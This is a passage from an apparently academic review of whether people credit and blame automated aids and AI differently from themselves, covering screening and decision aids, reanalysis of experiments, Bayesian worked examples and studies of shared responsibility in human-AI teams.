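Several better-known biases overlap with the claim, and a result that seems to support it may be due to one of them. The *fundamental attribution error*, a term from the psychologist Lee Ross, is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour too much by their character or ability and too little by their situation. If people make the same error about machines, an officer who watches the program clear ten nearly empty bags will give it too much credit. The claim predicts that she will instead point out how easy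 the bags were. Both the error and the claim predict that she will blame a defect in the program when it fails, so an experiment limited to a machine's errors can't distinguish the two explanations.

Research on luck favours the fundamental attribution error here. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found that people attribute success and failure too strongly to skill or effort and overlook chance. Hamilton and Lordan also conclude that observers tend to ignore luck when they explain someone else's success. If people overlook luck just as much when they judge machines, the claim is most likely to fail when the machine succeeds.

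The *actor-observer asymmetry* is the idea that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character, whether the outcome is good or bad. The officer's own successes can distinguish this idea from the claim. If she finds a knife, the asymmetry predicts that she will say it was in plain view, while the claim predicts that she will credit her skill.

For decades textbooks treated this asymmetry as firmly established. Then Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no asymmetry on average. Malle, Knobe and Nelson give its average effects as −0.015 to 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. But the meta-analysis did find the asymmetry for negative events and the reverse for positive ones, where people gave more internal explanations for their own behaviour than observers did. This is close to the pattern in the four cells,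 except that the comparison is with another person instead of a machine.

Many people also expect automation to be nearly perfect before they have used it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students were about to look for a camouflaged soldier in 200 photographs. Some would get help from a computer program and others from an earlier participant's answers. The experimenters warned both groups that the help was imperfect. On average, students predicted that the program would make about 14 errors (93 per cent right) and the person 46 (77 per cent right).

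The cognitive account predicts that students with such high expectations will credit the program's first success to ability, while the claim predicts that they will credit it to luck. In Deaux's reasoning about men and women, the program is like a man doing a masculine task. The claim may hold better for work that people expect machines to do badly. Zhuang and colleagues note that people prefer human advice on sensitive matters such as medical decisions and hiring, and if a program picks a good job candidate, a manager might well think it was lucky.

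Dzindolet and colleagues call this high expectation a "bias toward automation", which is easy to confuse with *automation bias*. Automation bias means using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of seeking out information and thinking it through. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it leads both novices and experts to miss problems that the machine fails to report and to follow its incorrect advice. Suppose the program clears a bag while the officer is busy with a passenger. Automation bias would lead her to let the bag through. If she thought the program's past successes were flukes, she would take another look.

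The same person could have both tendencies, and which one shows may depend on whether they see the program's answer before or after giving their own. In one of Dzindolet's experiments, students saw the program's answer first. They were wrong on 27 per cent of the photographs that the program got wrong and on 13 per cent of those it got right. Dzindolet and colleagues take this to show that misuse was more common than disuse, but anyone who gave sensible weight to a mostly accurate program would show some such gap. In other experiments, students saw the program's answer only after giving their own, and at the end chose whether their own answers or the program's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own.

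A choice like that looks like *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human. Algorithm aversion describes what people choose, and it may have causes unrelated to how they explain results.

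We can separate algorithm aversion from the claim by leaving the supervisor's own performance out of the choice. Suppose an officer must choose between the program and a colleague she has never met, who has the same record. Algorithm aversion predicts that she will pick the colleague. The claim does not predict this, because neither option involves her own skill. The two also differ when the program has an unbroken run of successes. The run should not set off an aversion to mistakes, since the program made none, but the claim predicts that the officer will still look for ways to explain it.

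The simplest alternative explanation is plain overconfidence. Suppose again that the officer and the program are both right on 70 bags in 100. An overconfident officer might believe she gets 80 right and rate the program correctly at 70. If the claim is right, she should also rate the program too low, perhaps at 60. She would prefer her own answers either way, so a researcher has to ask for both estimates to distinguish the two explanations. Dzindolet and colleagues apply self-serving bias only to people's estimates of themselves, and they expect the bias toward automation to raise people's estimates of the machine.

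People can also be overconfident without underrating the machine. Kandul and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes overestimate how well they can predict what an AI will do. An officer who does this might admire the program and still misjudge when to step in.

### When a different explanation is reasonable

Even a clear self-machine asymmetry is not proof of bias, because a person may have good reasons to expect more of one agent than of the other. Suppose the officer and the program now sort bags into three equally common types, so that someone who guesses at random is right one time in three. A skilled agent is right 90 per cent of the time. If *p* is the probability that an agent is skilled before we see it do anything, Bayes' rule gives the probability after one success:

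0.9*p* ÷ [0.9*p* + ⅓(1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 0.5, one success raises it to about 0.73. If *p* is 0.2, one success raises it only to about 0.40, so guessing is still the more likely explanation. Two observers who start with different values of *p* can therefore see the same success, reason correctly, and disagree about whether it was luck.

The calculation for failures is the same, with 0.1 and ⅔ in place of 0.9 and ⅓. Suppose the officer has long experience of the job and starts with a probability of 0.95 that she is skilled. All she knows about the program is that most such programs have been poor, so she starts with a probability of 0.2 that it is skilled.

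| | Before | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer is skilled | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Program is skilled | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Her conclusions fill all four cells of the claim. She concludes that her success shows skill, her failure was probably a slip, the program's success was probably luck, and its failure shows that it is no good. Her reasoning is still sound. As with her trainer's reports, any bias is in her starting expectations, here the 0.95 and the 0.2.

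As the record grows, the starting point matters less. Each success multiplies the odds that an agent is skilled by 2.7 (0.9 divided by ⅓). Seven straight successes raise the probability that the program is skilled from 0.2 to more than 0.99, and ten raise it to about 0.9998. If the program then made a mistake, the probability would still be about 0.999. A guesser would get ten in a row only once in 59,049 attempts. An officer who still says, after such a record, that the program is guessing has made an error, unless she initially thought it was extremely unlikely to be skilled.

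The calculation rules out guessing, but not every other explanation that credits the program with little skill. If all ten bags held the same model of pistol, the program may recognise that pistol and nothing else. And if a vendor had tested 59,000 guessing programs and brought the best one, a perfect score on ten bags would be no surprise. The officer can deal with both doubts by choosing the next ten bags herself.

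*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* reports an experiment in which 900 online participants saw the same sequences of outcomes, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A higher past success rate changed participants' beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human, less when they thought it was an AI, and least when they thought it was a random device. People thus gave an AI's successes less weight than a person's, as the claim would suggest, but they didn't treat them as mere luck. This doesn't test the claim directly, because participants were comparing the AI with another person and not with themselves. People who begin with different expectations may also reasonably revise their beliefs by different amounts, as the officer's numbers show.

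To show a bias, a researcher would have to ask supervisors for their expectations before giving them equal records for themselves and the machine, then compare their revised beliefs with those given by Bayes' rule. Without knowing the supervisors' initial expectations, the researcher might not be able to tell a biased supervisor from a well-informed one.

### From a bias to a harm

Whether such a bias would make supervision worse is a separate question. The argument that it would has five premises, and it fails if any of them is false. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the conclusion only about a 33% chance. The most serious objection to each premise appears directly after it.

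1. *Supervisors explain their own results and the machine's differently.* People tend to overlook luck whoever succeeds, as Hong and Henrich found, so they may credit the machine's successes to skill as readily as their own.

2. *The explanations differ more than the evidence warrants.* The officer knows that she glanced away just before she missed a knife, and she has no such knowledge about the program. Some of the difference is therefore legitimate, and an experimenter who can't measure what she knows can't tell how much.

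3. *The explanations change how reliable the supervisor thinks each agent is.* In an experiment that Chicago Booth describes, 1,000 people predicted five coin flips, and those who happened to guess well expected to do better on the next 20, although they knew that the results were pure chance. If people expect more success even after results that they know to be luck, calling the machine lucky may do little to lower their opinion of it.

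4. *Perceived reliability changes reliance.* People have other reasons for keeping to their own answers. In one of Dzindolet's experiments, 17 per cent of students with an automated aid, and 44 per cent of those with a human one, explained that they felt morally obliged to rely on themselves.

5. *The change in reliance makes oversight worse.* A supervisor who is inclined to accept whatever the machine reports might check it more carefully if she thought that its successes were lucky, so the two biases could partly cancel out. They would do so only where people rely on the machine too much to begin with, and in the forecasting research that Dietvorst and colleagues summarise, where algorithms consistently beat people, extra suspicion would usually have led to worse forecasts.

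## How people explain their own results and an aid's results

Researchers have to record supervisors' results separately from the aid's to find out whether supervisors explain the two differently. If a security officer sees the aid's mark before she looks at a bag, it may influence her answer, and researchers can't tell whether she or the aid detected the knife. The most useful experiments therefore have people answer first, then show them the aid's answer, and then show them the correct answer.

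### A task with two separate records

In the fullest experiment of this kind, van Maanen and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO had 79 college students predict the next number in a sequence of 1s, 2s and 3s. The students read that a software company wanted to evaluate its pattern-learning program before using it on naval ships. To keep them from expecting a nearly perfect machine, the researchers also told them that both people and the program made mistakes, and that with training each was right about 70 per cent of the time.

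The sequence repeated the pattern 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, but the researchers had changed 10 of every 100 numbers at random so that nobody could predict it perfectly. They had also fixed the program's answers in advance to be right on about 70 per cent of trials, with errors at random points. After 40 practice trials, each student completed two blocks of 100 trials and filled in a questionnaire after each block.

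Forty of the students gave their own answer before they saw the program's, and the other 39 saw the program's answer first. In the group that answered first, each trial used four rows of buttons. Suppose the last five numbers were 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A student who has worked out the pattern presses 2 on the top row. The program's answer, 3, lights up on the second row. On the third row the student makes a final choice, either keeping 2 or switching to 3. The correct number then lights up on the bottom row, in green if the final choice was right and in red if it was wrong. If the number is 2, the student's prediction was right and the program's was wrong. If it is 3, because this is one of the altered numbers, the student's prediction was wrong even though she had worked out the pattern.

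### Excuses for errors

In the questionnaire, students rated how much temporary, uncontrollable and external factors had caused their own errors, and did the same for the program's errors. The scale ran from −3 (absolutely not) to 3 (absolutely).

| Cause of errors | Own errors | Program's errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary factors | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Uncontrollable factors | −0.26 | −0.85 | 0.59 |
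| External factors | −0.79 | −1.09 | 0.30 |

The differences were statistically significant for temporary and uncontrollable factors but not for external factors. All three were in the direction the claim predicts, with students excusing their own errors slightly more than the program's. However, the differences were small for a scale with a six-point range.

The students' ratings of their own errors don't look very self-serving. The average rating for outside factors was negative, which means that students tended to reject them as the cause. The students did have a good outside excuse, since a tenth of the numbers were random, but according to van Maanen they did not suspect this and thought they had the pattern slightly wrong.

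The students did not think they were better than the program either. Those who answered first estimated their own reliability at 48.5 per cent and the program's at 63. Both estimates were too low, since the actual figures were about 52.5 and 70. The students therefore underestimated the program's lead, putting it at 14.5 points when it was about 17.5. This error is in their own favour, but it is much smaller than that of an officer who believes she is better than an equally reliable aid. Yet when the students disagreed with the program, they followed it only about half the time.

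Whether the students' explanations were biased depends on what caused the errors. A student who knew the pattern would have been right on 90 trials in 100, and one who pressed 2 every time would have been right on about 40. The typical student was right on 52.5, and so had learned only part of the pattern. The altered numbers could have caused at most 10 of this student's 47 or 48 errors per block, and practice might have removed many of the rest. Students could therefore reasonably see their own errors as somewhat temporary. They had less reason to expect the program to improve, because its reliability stayed at about 70 per cent.

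The ratings for uncontrollable factors are harder to defend. Students rejected these factors as an explanation more firmly for the program than for themselves, even though the program's errors were random and nothing it did could have prevented them. But the students could not have known how the researchers had produced the errors. The question is also ambiguous for a machine, because a student who had read that reliability depended on training might have thought that the company could have prevented the errors by training its program better.

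Students also knew more about their own errors. On the same scale from −3 to 3, they rated how understandable their own decision process was at an average of 0.64, and the program's at −0.93. This gap of 1.57 points is more than twice as large as any difference in how students explained errors.

Van Maanen had predicted the result from the fundamental attribution error, without assuming that students wanted to protect their pride. The experiment can't separate the two accounts, because students explained only errors. It also had no group that worked with a human partner, so students might have explained another student's errors in the same way.

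### Forty students counted twice

The statistical evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the researchers appear to have counted two questionnaires from one student as if they came from two people. The tests for temporary and uncontrollable factors have 79 degrees of freedom, so each compared 80 pairs of ratings. That matches the 40 students who answered first, counted once for each of the two blocks. Elsewhere in the same chapter, tests on a single block have 39 degrees of freedom, as expected with 40 students.

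This matters because people tend to answer the same question similarly the second time, so 80 questionnaires from 40 students contain less information than 80 questionnaires from 80 students. A rough correction is possible. Let *r* be the correlation between the self-machine difference in a student's first questionnaire and the difference in the second. Then

corrected *t* = reported *t* ÷ √(1 + *r*)

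where *t* is the average difference divided by its standard error. With 40 students, *t* has to exceed about 2.02 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Correlation between blocks | *t*, temporary factors | *t*, uncontrollable factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the two blocks are unrelated) | 2.02 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.38 |
| 1 (the student answers identically) | 1.43 | 2.06 |

The difference for uncontrollable factors remains significant in the worst case, but only barely. The difference for temporary factors is borderline at best, and any positive correlation makes it non-significant. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, because under Weiner's expectancy principle a supervisor's forecasts should depend more on stability than on controllability.

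The result for external factors is also less clear than "no difference" suggests. The gap of 0.30 is almost as large as the 0.36 gap for temporary factors, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66, even before correcting for counting students twice. Students may well have excused their own errors slightly more on all three dimensions, or on only one.

An earlier conference paper (van Dongen and van Maanen, 2006) reported that about 40 students explained their own results differently from an aid's, but it probably doesn't count as a separate confirmation. The thesis chapter draws partly on that paper, and the thesis gives the same age range, average age and payment for both groups of students, so many of them may be the same people. A study with new participants in another laboratory would be a stronger confirmation, preferably with an aid whose errors have causes that the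 participants can discover. Van Dongen and van Maanen later published a journal article on the subject, *A framework for explaining reliance on decision aids* (2013).

### Losing a game to a machine

The Dutch students never explained a success, their own or the program's. Studies of games partly address this, because a person's loss to a machine is also the machine's success. *When people are defeated by artificial intelligence in a competition task* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) reports three experiments in which people lost a game of logic. Some believed their opponent was an AI, and others believed it was a person. Everyone actually played a simple computer program that the researchers had set up to win.

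In the first experiment, Japanese students played a version of the game Nim with sticks of three colours. Two players take turns removing any number of sticks of a single colour, and whoever takes the last stick loses. One method guarantees a win from certain positions. The program had this method built in and always started from a position where it worked.

The other two experiments, one with Japanese and one with American adults, used a game played with a row of ten coins. The players take turns removing a coin from either end, and the player with more money at the end wins. The first player can get all the coins in odd positions, or all those in even positions, by starting at the matching end and then always taking the coin next to the one the opponent has just removed. In the row that Yokoi and Nakayachi used, the coins in odd positions totalled 170 yen and those in even positions 212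 yen. The program went first, so it could get 212 yen whatever the other player did.

Afterwards, players rated from 1 to 7 how much each of four causes explained their loss: their own lack of ability, their lack of effort, the opponent's ability, and bad luck. In all three experiments, they rated the opponent's ability well above bad luck.

| Players | Game | Players in the analysis | Opponent's ability minus luck, in standard deviations |
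|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese students | Sticks | 58 of 74 | 1.73 |
| Japanese adults | Coins | 311 of 788 | 1.06 |
| American adults | Coins | 125 of 500 | 0.65 |

Yokoi and Nakayachi predicted that people would cite the opponent's ability more, and luck less, after losing to an AI than after losing to a person, because people expect machines to perform consistently. They found no significant difference in any of the experiments. The American participants did expect an AI to play more consistently than a human (average ratings of 5.16 and 4.58 out of 7), but this didn't noticeably change how they explained their defeat.

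These results count against the claim that people put a machine's success down to luck. The coin game results are more striking because luck was a good explanation there. The researchers had told players that chance decided who went first and how the coins lay. If that had been true, a player who went second and lost to an opponent who knew the method would have been unlucky, since no choice of coins could have won the game. The luck score included direct questions about the order of play and the layout of the coins, but players still gave more weight to the opponent's ability than to luck. They seem to have overlooked chance, the mistake that Hong and Henrich describe.

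But the researchers may have exaggerated this by excluding certain players. They left out everyone who fully understood how to win and everyone who noticed that the game was rigged, the people most likely to have realised that going second was a serious handicap. Together with checks on attention and on whether players believed their human opponent was real, these rules removed three quarters of the Americans.

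The exclusions also weaken the comparison between AI and human opponents. In the experiment with Japanese adults, the analysis kept about 50 per cent of the people who thought they were playing an AI but only 29 per cent of those who thought they were playing a person. The experiment assigned people to the groups at random, but after the exclusions the groups may have differed in how suspicious or attentive their members were.

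The games had no dice or hidden cards, so it was natural to think the better player had won. People might mention luck more readily if a machine beat them at poker or forecast the weather well. Each person also played only one game against the opponent, whereas a supervisor sees an aid succeed many times. Repeated success makes luck a less plausible explanation but gives the supervisor more chances to dismiss particular successes as easy.

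An opponent's success also differs from an aid's because it can excuse the person's loss. A player who calls the machine brilliant is attributing her loss to a cause outside herself. The Americans rated the opponent's ability as a more important cause than their own lack of ability, while both Japanese samples did the reverse. This fits the weaker self-serving bias that Mezulis and colleagues found in Asian samples, although even the Americans rated their own lack of ability as more important than bad luck.

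Praising a machine can protect a person's pride just as well as calling its success lucky. If a screening program finds a knife that a security officer missed, she might say that the program got lucky, or that no human could match a machine at spotting blades. Both explanations excuse her, but the first gives her a reason to ignore the program next time, and the second gives her a reason to follow it. We can't predict which she will choose just from knowing that she wants to protect her pride.

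### Looking for luck in a machine's successes

There is little direct evidence beyond these games. Yokoi and Nakayachi described their study as the first, to their knowledge, of how people explain losing to an AI. Later studies of AI have mostly addressed other questions. In the experiment with college students and generative AI, participants did not rate luck as a possible cause. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* measured how a machine's past successes changed people's beliefs, but did not ask them to explain any success. Neither study can show whether people who see a language model answer correctly think it knew the answer or got it right by luck.

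Changes in trust offer an indirect clue to how people explain an aid's results. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, they answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. One would expect this if people dismissed the successes as luck and took the failures seriously.

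An unbiased person who expects an aid to succeed would also lose more trust after a failure than she gains after a success. Suppose she thinks the aid is equally likely to be a good one, right 90 per cent of the time, or a mediocre one, right 60 per cent of the time. Her estimate of its reliability is then 75 per cent. By Bayes' rule, one success should raise the estimate to 78 per cent and one failure should lower it to 66 per cent. The failure moves her estimate three times as far because she expected a success. For anyone who reasons this way, the chance of a success multiplied by the rise equals the chance of a failure multiplied by the fall (here 0.75 × 3 = 0.25 × 9). To show that people discount a machine's successes, a researcher would have to find that successes raise trust by less than this balance requires.

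A more direct test could use the Dutch number task and ask how many correct answers were lucky guesses. If we assume for simplicity that on each trial a person or program either knows the next number or guesses at random among the three, a program that is right on 70 of 100 trials knew 55 answers and guessed 15 correctly. A student who is right on 52.5 trials knew only about 29 and guessed about 24 correctly. Luck would then account for about 21 per cent of the program's successes and 45 per cent of the student's.

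An unbiased student who knew both scores would therefore attribute more of her own successes than the program's to luck. The claim predicts the opposite, so the two patterns would be easy to tell apart. A second group, who believed the program's answers came from another student, would show whether people explain a machine's successes differently from a person's.

The researchers would have to change one detail of the original task. They had altered a tenth of the numbers in the sequence before inserting the program's errors, so the program should have been right on about 7 in 10 of the altered numbers too. A real pattern-learning program could have predicted those numbers only by chance, so a student who noticed these successes could reasonably have called them lucky.

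## Who gets credit and blame for a joint result

In the Dutch number task, the student and the program had separate records, but many aids don't leave a record of their own. A screening program may only outline a suspicious area on the X-ray image and leave the decision to the officer, so the two produce a single answer for each bag. If that answer is wrong, the officer has to judge how much of the failure was hers and how much was the program's. A self-serving bias would lead her to take a larger share of the credit for their successes than of the blame for their failures.

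There may be no single correct way to divide credit or blame for a joint result. Suppose the officer notices a thin blade only when the program outlines it, and the outline is useless unless she then looks closely. If either were missing, the blade would get through, so she could reasonably say that the success depended entirely on her and also entirely on the program. She can give both answers on a questionnaire with a separate scale for each, but not on a slider that runs from "me" to "the program", where any credit she gives herself reduces the program's share.

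An officer who takes 60 per cent of the credit for a result she reached with an automated system is not necessarily biased. To judge whether she is, researchers need something to compare her answer with. They can compare the share of credit she takes for successes with the share of blame she takes for failures. They can also ask what share she would give somebody else in her position, or what share she would take if her partner were a person. These comparisons answer different questions, and some studies seem to contradict each other only because they made different comparisons.

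### Evidence that people favour themselves

In *Are Computers Scapegoats*, Moon and Nass (1998) asked under what circumstances users blame computers for failures. Their question was about when people do this, though later researchers have cited the work as evidence that people blame computers for their own mistakes. In *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), Moon identified one such circumstance, finding that how self-serving people were depended on whether they had told the computer about themselves. Someone who has confided in a computer may treat it more like an acquaintance than a tool.

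*When the robot criticizes you* (You, Nie and colleagues, 2011) reports a more direct test, in which 63 people learned a physical movement from a robot, tried to copy it, and then heard the robot rate their performance. A hidden operator controlled the robot, and each person received a good, neutral or bad rating at random. People who received a bad rating tended to dismiss it and blame the robot, while those who received a good one took the credit themselves.

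Because the ratings were random, the praise deserved as much doubt as the criticism. But people who expected to do well could reasonably have doubted the criticism more, like the officer reading her trainer's reports. The robot both taught the movement and judged how well people did it, so people who blamed it may have thought it taught badly or judged unfairly. The experiment also can't show whether people would have treated a person's criticism differently, because it had no human trainer for comparison.

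The navigation survey by Brown and colleagues covered paper maps, web-based route planners and satellite navigation. Each of the 113 adults described a memorable journey they had made, how well it went and what contributed to the result. The researchers sorted 88 of the accounts into categories. People whose journey was a complete success cited their own ability more often than one would expect if success made no difference. Those with disastrous journeys more often cited the navigation aid, and those with annoying delays more often cited other outside factors.

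The evidence on failure is limited, since only 9 journeys were disastrous and 13 had annoying delays, compared with 59 that went well. The seven people who had mixed feelings about their journey cited their own ability more often than expected, which doesn't fit the pattern. The categories also overlap. One person wrote that a Garmin device "definitely was the reason we got lost", and the researchers classed this as an outside factor rather than a navigation aid. People also chose which journey to describe, and one ruined by a faulty device may make a better story than one ruined by the traveller's inattention.

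The same participants read three short stories about other people on their way to a pub. Each traveller arrived on time, took a wrong turn and arrived a little late, or was still lost after an hour. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much the traveller's skill and the aid's information had contributed. They rated the aid about 1.6 points higher when the traveller arrived on time than when the traveller was late or lost. They rated the traveller's skill about 0.6 points lower when the traveller arrived on time, but this difference was statistically significant only compared with the late traveller.

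People thus credited their own successes to skill and blamed their failures on the aid, and did the reverse for other people. However, Brown and colleagues measured these judgments differently. For their own journeys, people wrote whatever came to mind and the researchers classified it, while for other people's journeys they filled in two scales. Someone who believes that both skill and the aid mattered can rate both highly, but may mention only one in a sentence. People also knew a great deal about their own journeys but had only a line or two about the stranger's. If a story mentions a wrong turn but no fault in the satellite navigation, it is natural to assume that the driver made the mistake.

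Even so, when a stranger succeeded with an aid, participants gave the aid more credit, which fits poorly with the idea that people dismiss a machine's successes.

### Help on request and help that interrupts

In *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, Serenko and Cocosila (2004) had 30 university students imagine four situations at work with the animated assistants that Microsoft Office once included, such as the paper clip. In two, they ask the assistant how to stop a table from breaking across pages, and it either finds the answer or doesn't. In the other two, the assistant interrupts a difficult spreadsheet task with a tip about keyboard shortcuts, which either speeds up the work or makes them lose their place. For each situation, the students wrote down the main cause of the result.

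| Situation | Cited themselves | Cited the assistant | Cited the help menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for help, and it worked | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Asked for help, and it failed | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Assistant interrupted, and it helped | 25% | 75% | none |
| Assistant interrupted, and it did harm | 20% | 80% | none |

When the students had asked for help, they cited themselves slightly more often after a failure than after a success, the opposite of a self-serving pattern. When the assistant interrupted, they cited themselves slightly more often after a success. Both differences are small compared with the effect of who had started the exchange. The students gave an assistant that interrupted most of the credit for successes and most of the blame for failures.

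Students also rated each result on a scale from 1 (totally due to the agent) to 7 (totally due to me). For help on request, they rated themselves 0.40 points more responsible after failure than after success. For interruptions, they rated themselves 0.27 points more responsible after success than after failure. Neither difference was statistically significant. Serenko and Cocosila argue that these opposite directions show that the bias depends on the type of help, but the evidence for this is weak. The two differences are 0.67 points apart, and with 30 students that gap would be significant only if they had a correlation of about 0.6 or more across students.

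The students who rated a success as more important tended to give the assistant more of the credit. If they were protecting their pride, we would expect the opposite, because people have more reason to claim an important success. The relationship was modest (a standardized coefficient of about a third), and in a sample of 30 it could easily be due to chance.

*Are interface agents scapegoats?* (Serenko, 2007) reports an experiment with 202 Office users. As the assistant became more autonomous, users gave it more blame for failures and more credit for successes. They did not consistently credit themselves for success and blame the assistant for failure.

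If people give a more autonomous program more of both the credit and the blame, they are probably just attributing the result to whoever did most of the work. The 2004 paper calls this a link between autonomy and self-serving bias, but a supervisor protecting her pride would blame the more autonomous program for more of the failures and keep the credit for the successes.

The navigation study shows the same pattern. Satellite navigation chooses each turn, while a traveller with a paper map has to choose. In the stories about other people, participants rated the traveller's skill about 1.7 points higher with a paper map than with satellite navigation, and rated the map itself about 1.3 points lower than the satellite navigation. When participants described their own journeys, users of satellite navigation cited the aid more often than expected and their own ability less often, while map users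 cited their own ability more often.

For the screening officers, this would mean that the program's design affects how they divide credit and blame. An officer who presses a button to see an outline would take more of both than one whose program stops the belt by itself. To show that she is also self-serving, researchers would need to find that she takes a smaller share of the responsibility for failures than for successes with the same program.

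### A treasure hunt and a quiz

The assistant studies of 2004 relied on imagined situations. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 college students out to find three real hidden treasures as fast as possible, using a smartphone app they had been told to think of as an intelligent teammate. When the students came back, they learned that they had finished either first or 68th among 74 treasure hunters. The researchers had assigned these rankings without regard to how the students had done.

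Winning or losing had no significant effect on how much agency students attributed to the app (*p* = 0.15) or to themselves (*p* = 0.06). But this is weak evidence that the bias was absent. The agency students attributed to themselves differed in the self-serving direction by roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a fairly large effect if it held up. About one time in four, an experiment with two groups of about 15 will miss an effect as large as the average one that Mezulis and colleagues found.

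The questions were also about control and intent rather than directly about credit and blame. Students rated their agreement with "I felt that I had control over the game process" and, for the app, with a statement that it "deliberately acted in the given way". A student can feel in control of a game and still blame herself for losing it. She can also think an app gave terrible directions without believing it did so on purpose.

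The results depended on how sociable students said they were. Less sociable students felt more in control after winning than after losing, as self-serving bias would predict. But they did not blame the app, and they rated its actions as less deliberate after a loss than after a win. Among more sociable students, winning or losing made little difference or had the reverse effect.

Jia and colleagues suggest that self-esteem explains the difference between sociable and less sociable players, since less sociable people tend to have lower self-esteem and may use the bias to protect it. But in *When success doesn't stick*, the German students who showed the bias were those with higher self-esteem. The sociability difference was also found among only 31 students and may be due to chance, so it needs to be replicated in a larger sample before anyone tries to explain it.

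*What to Blame?* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that compared human teammates with a random factor. According to a summary by the University of Portsmouth (2024), 426 students took a computerised quiz and were then paired with either a person who had taken the same quiz or a virtual robot. After receiving feedback on the team's performance, they assessed themselves and their partner. Later they could swap their partner for another drawn at random.

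Suppose a student and her partner are each equally likely to be strong or weak. A team gets good feedback 90 per cent of the time if both are strong, 50 per cent if only one is, and 10 per cent if neither is. After good feedback, an unbiased student would raise her estimate of the chance that she is strong from 50 to 70 per cent, and do the same for her partner. After bad feedback, she would lower both estimates to 30 per cent. A student who shifts blame might instead lower her estimate for herself only to 45 per cent and her estimate for her partner to 15 per cent.

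Students with a human partner gave more weight to good feedback than to bad when they judged themselves, but they did the same for their partner, so they didn't shift blame in this way. In the example, such a student might raise both chances to 75 per cent after good feedback but lower them only to 40 per cent after bad. She would end up overconfident about the whole team. This overconfidence made students reluctant to swap partners even when a new one might have been better.

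With the robot, students weighed good and bad feedback similarly and held more accurate beliefs about themselves. Coutts and colleagues ran a further experiment to check this finding and found that beliefs were more distorted when outcomes came from human actions.

The experiment shows that having something else to blame is not enough to produce the bias. One of the researchers, Zahra Murad, concluded more broadly that people are less biased when they work with robots and AI tools. But the robot stood for a random quantity and had no ability of its own, so it is a poor stand-in for a program that recognises knives, and the experiment doesn't show what people do with a capable machine.

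### Taking more responsibility beside an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports the results most directly opposed to the idea that people blame the machine. In four experiments, 1,801 online participants read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. An audit had found the team responsible for an error, but the story didn't indicate which member had caused it. One member was human, and the other was an AI system for half of the participants and a second employee for the rest.

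Participants divided responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100. Higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human member or, in teams of two people, for the participant or the first employee. In some experiments participants imagined being that person, and in others they judged someone else.

| Experiment | Participants | Error | Person judged | Beside an AI | Beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
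| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified figures | Someone else | about 65 | 51 |
| 2 | as above | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | Oneself | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | as above | Discrimination | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another person, even when they were judging themselves. The differences ranged from 7 to about 14 points.

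Nyilasy and colleagues explain this by *perceived autonomy*, which is how free an agent seems to act on its own judgement. People blame someone less if orders or a narrow role left them little choice. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, for example, executives got more of the blame than the mechanics they had pressured. An AI system also works within instructions and limits set by people. If people see it as merely carrying out a task, they will look for someone who could have questioned or overruled it, and the only such person on the team is its human partner.

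The second experiment tested this by asking participants, after they had divided the responsibility, to rate which team member was more autonomous. They saw the human as considerably more autonomous than the AI. Working beside an AI raised the responsibility participants assigned to the human by about 12 points, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points, or 44 per cent.

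The 44 per cent may be too high. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, using similar sliders, so some may have given the human more autonomy to justify their earlier answer. A stronger test would change the AI's autonomy in the story and see whether participants assigned responsibility differently. Participants were also judging somebody else, so we don't know whether autonomy explains why people accept more responsibility themselves.

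An alternative explanation is *self-threat*, which here means the feeling that AI undermines one's worth as an employee. People who feel this way might accept responsibility for errors to show that they still matter. But in the third experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI did not report significantly more threat than those who imagined working with a colleague, so threat can't explain why the AI group took more responsibility.

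Within the experiment, however, people who felt more threatened took less responsibility, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point threat scale, as the motivational account of self-serving bias predicts. The experiment therefore rules out self-threat as the cause of the extra responsibility, though threatened people may still make excuses. An imagined job at a bank may be too mild a threat to matter much, and people whose employer is replacing half the department with software may react differently.

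Nyilasy and colleagues also tested whether people took more responsibility because they thought the AI had less of a mind. In the fourth experiment, participants rated the AI as less capable of things like making plans and telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not explain how they divided responsibility.

### The bias that remained

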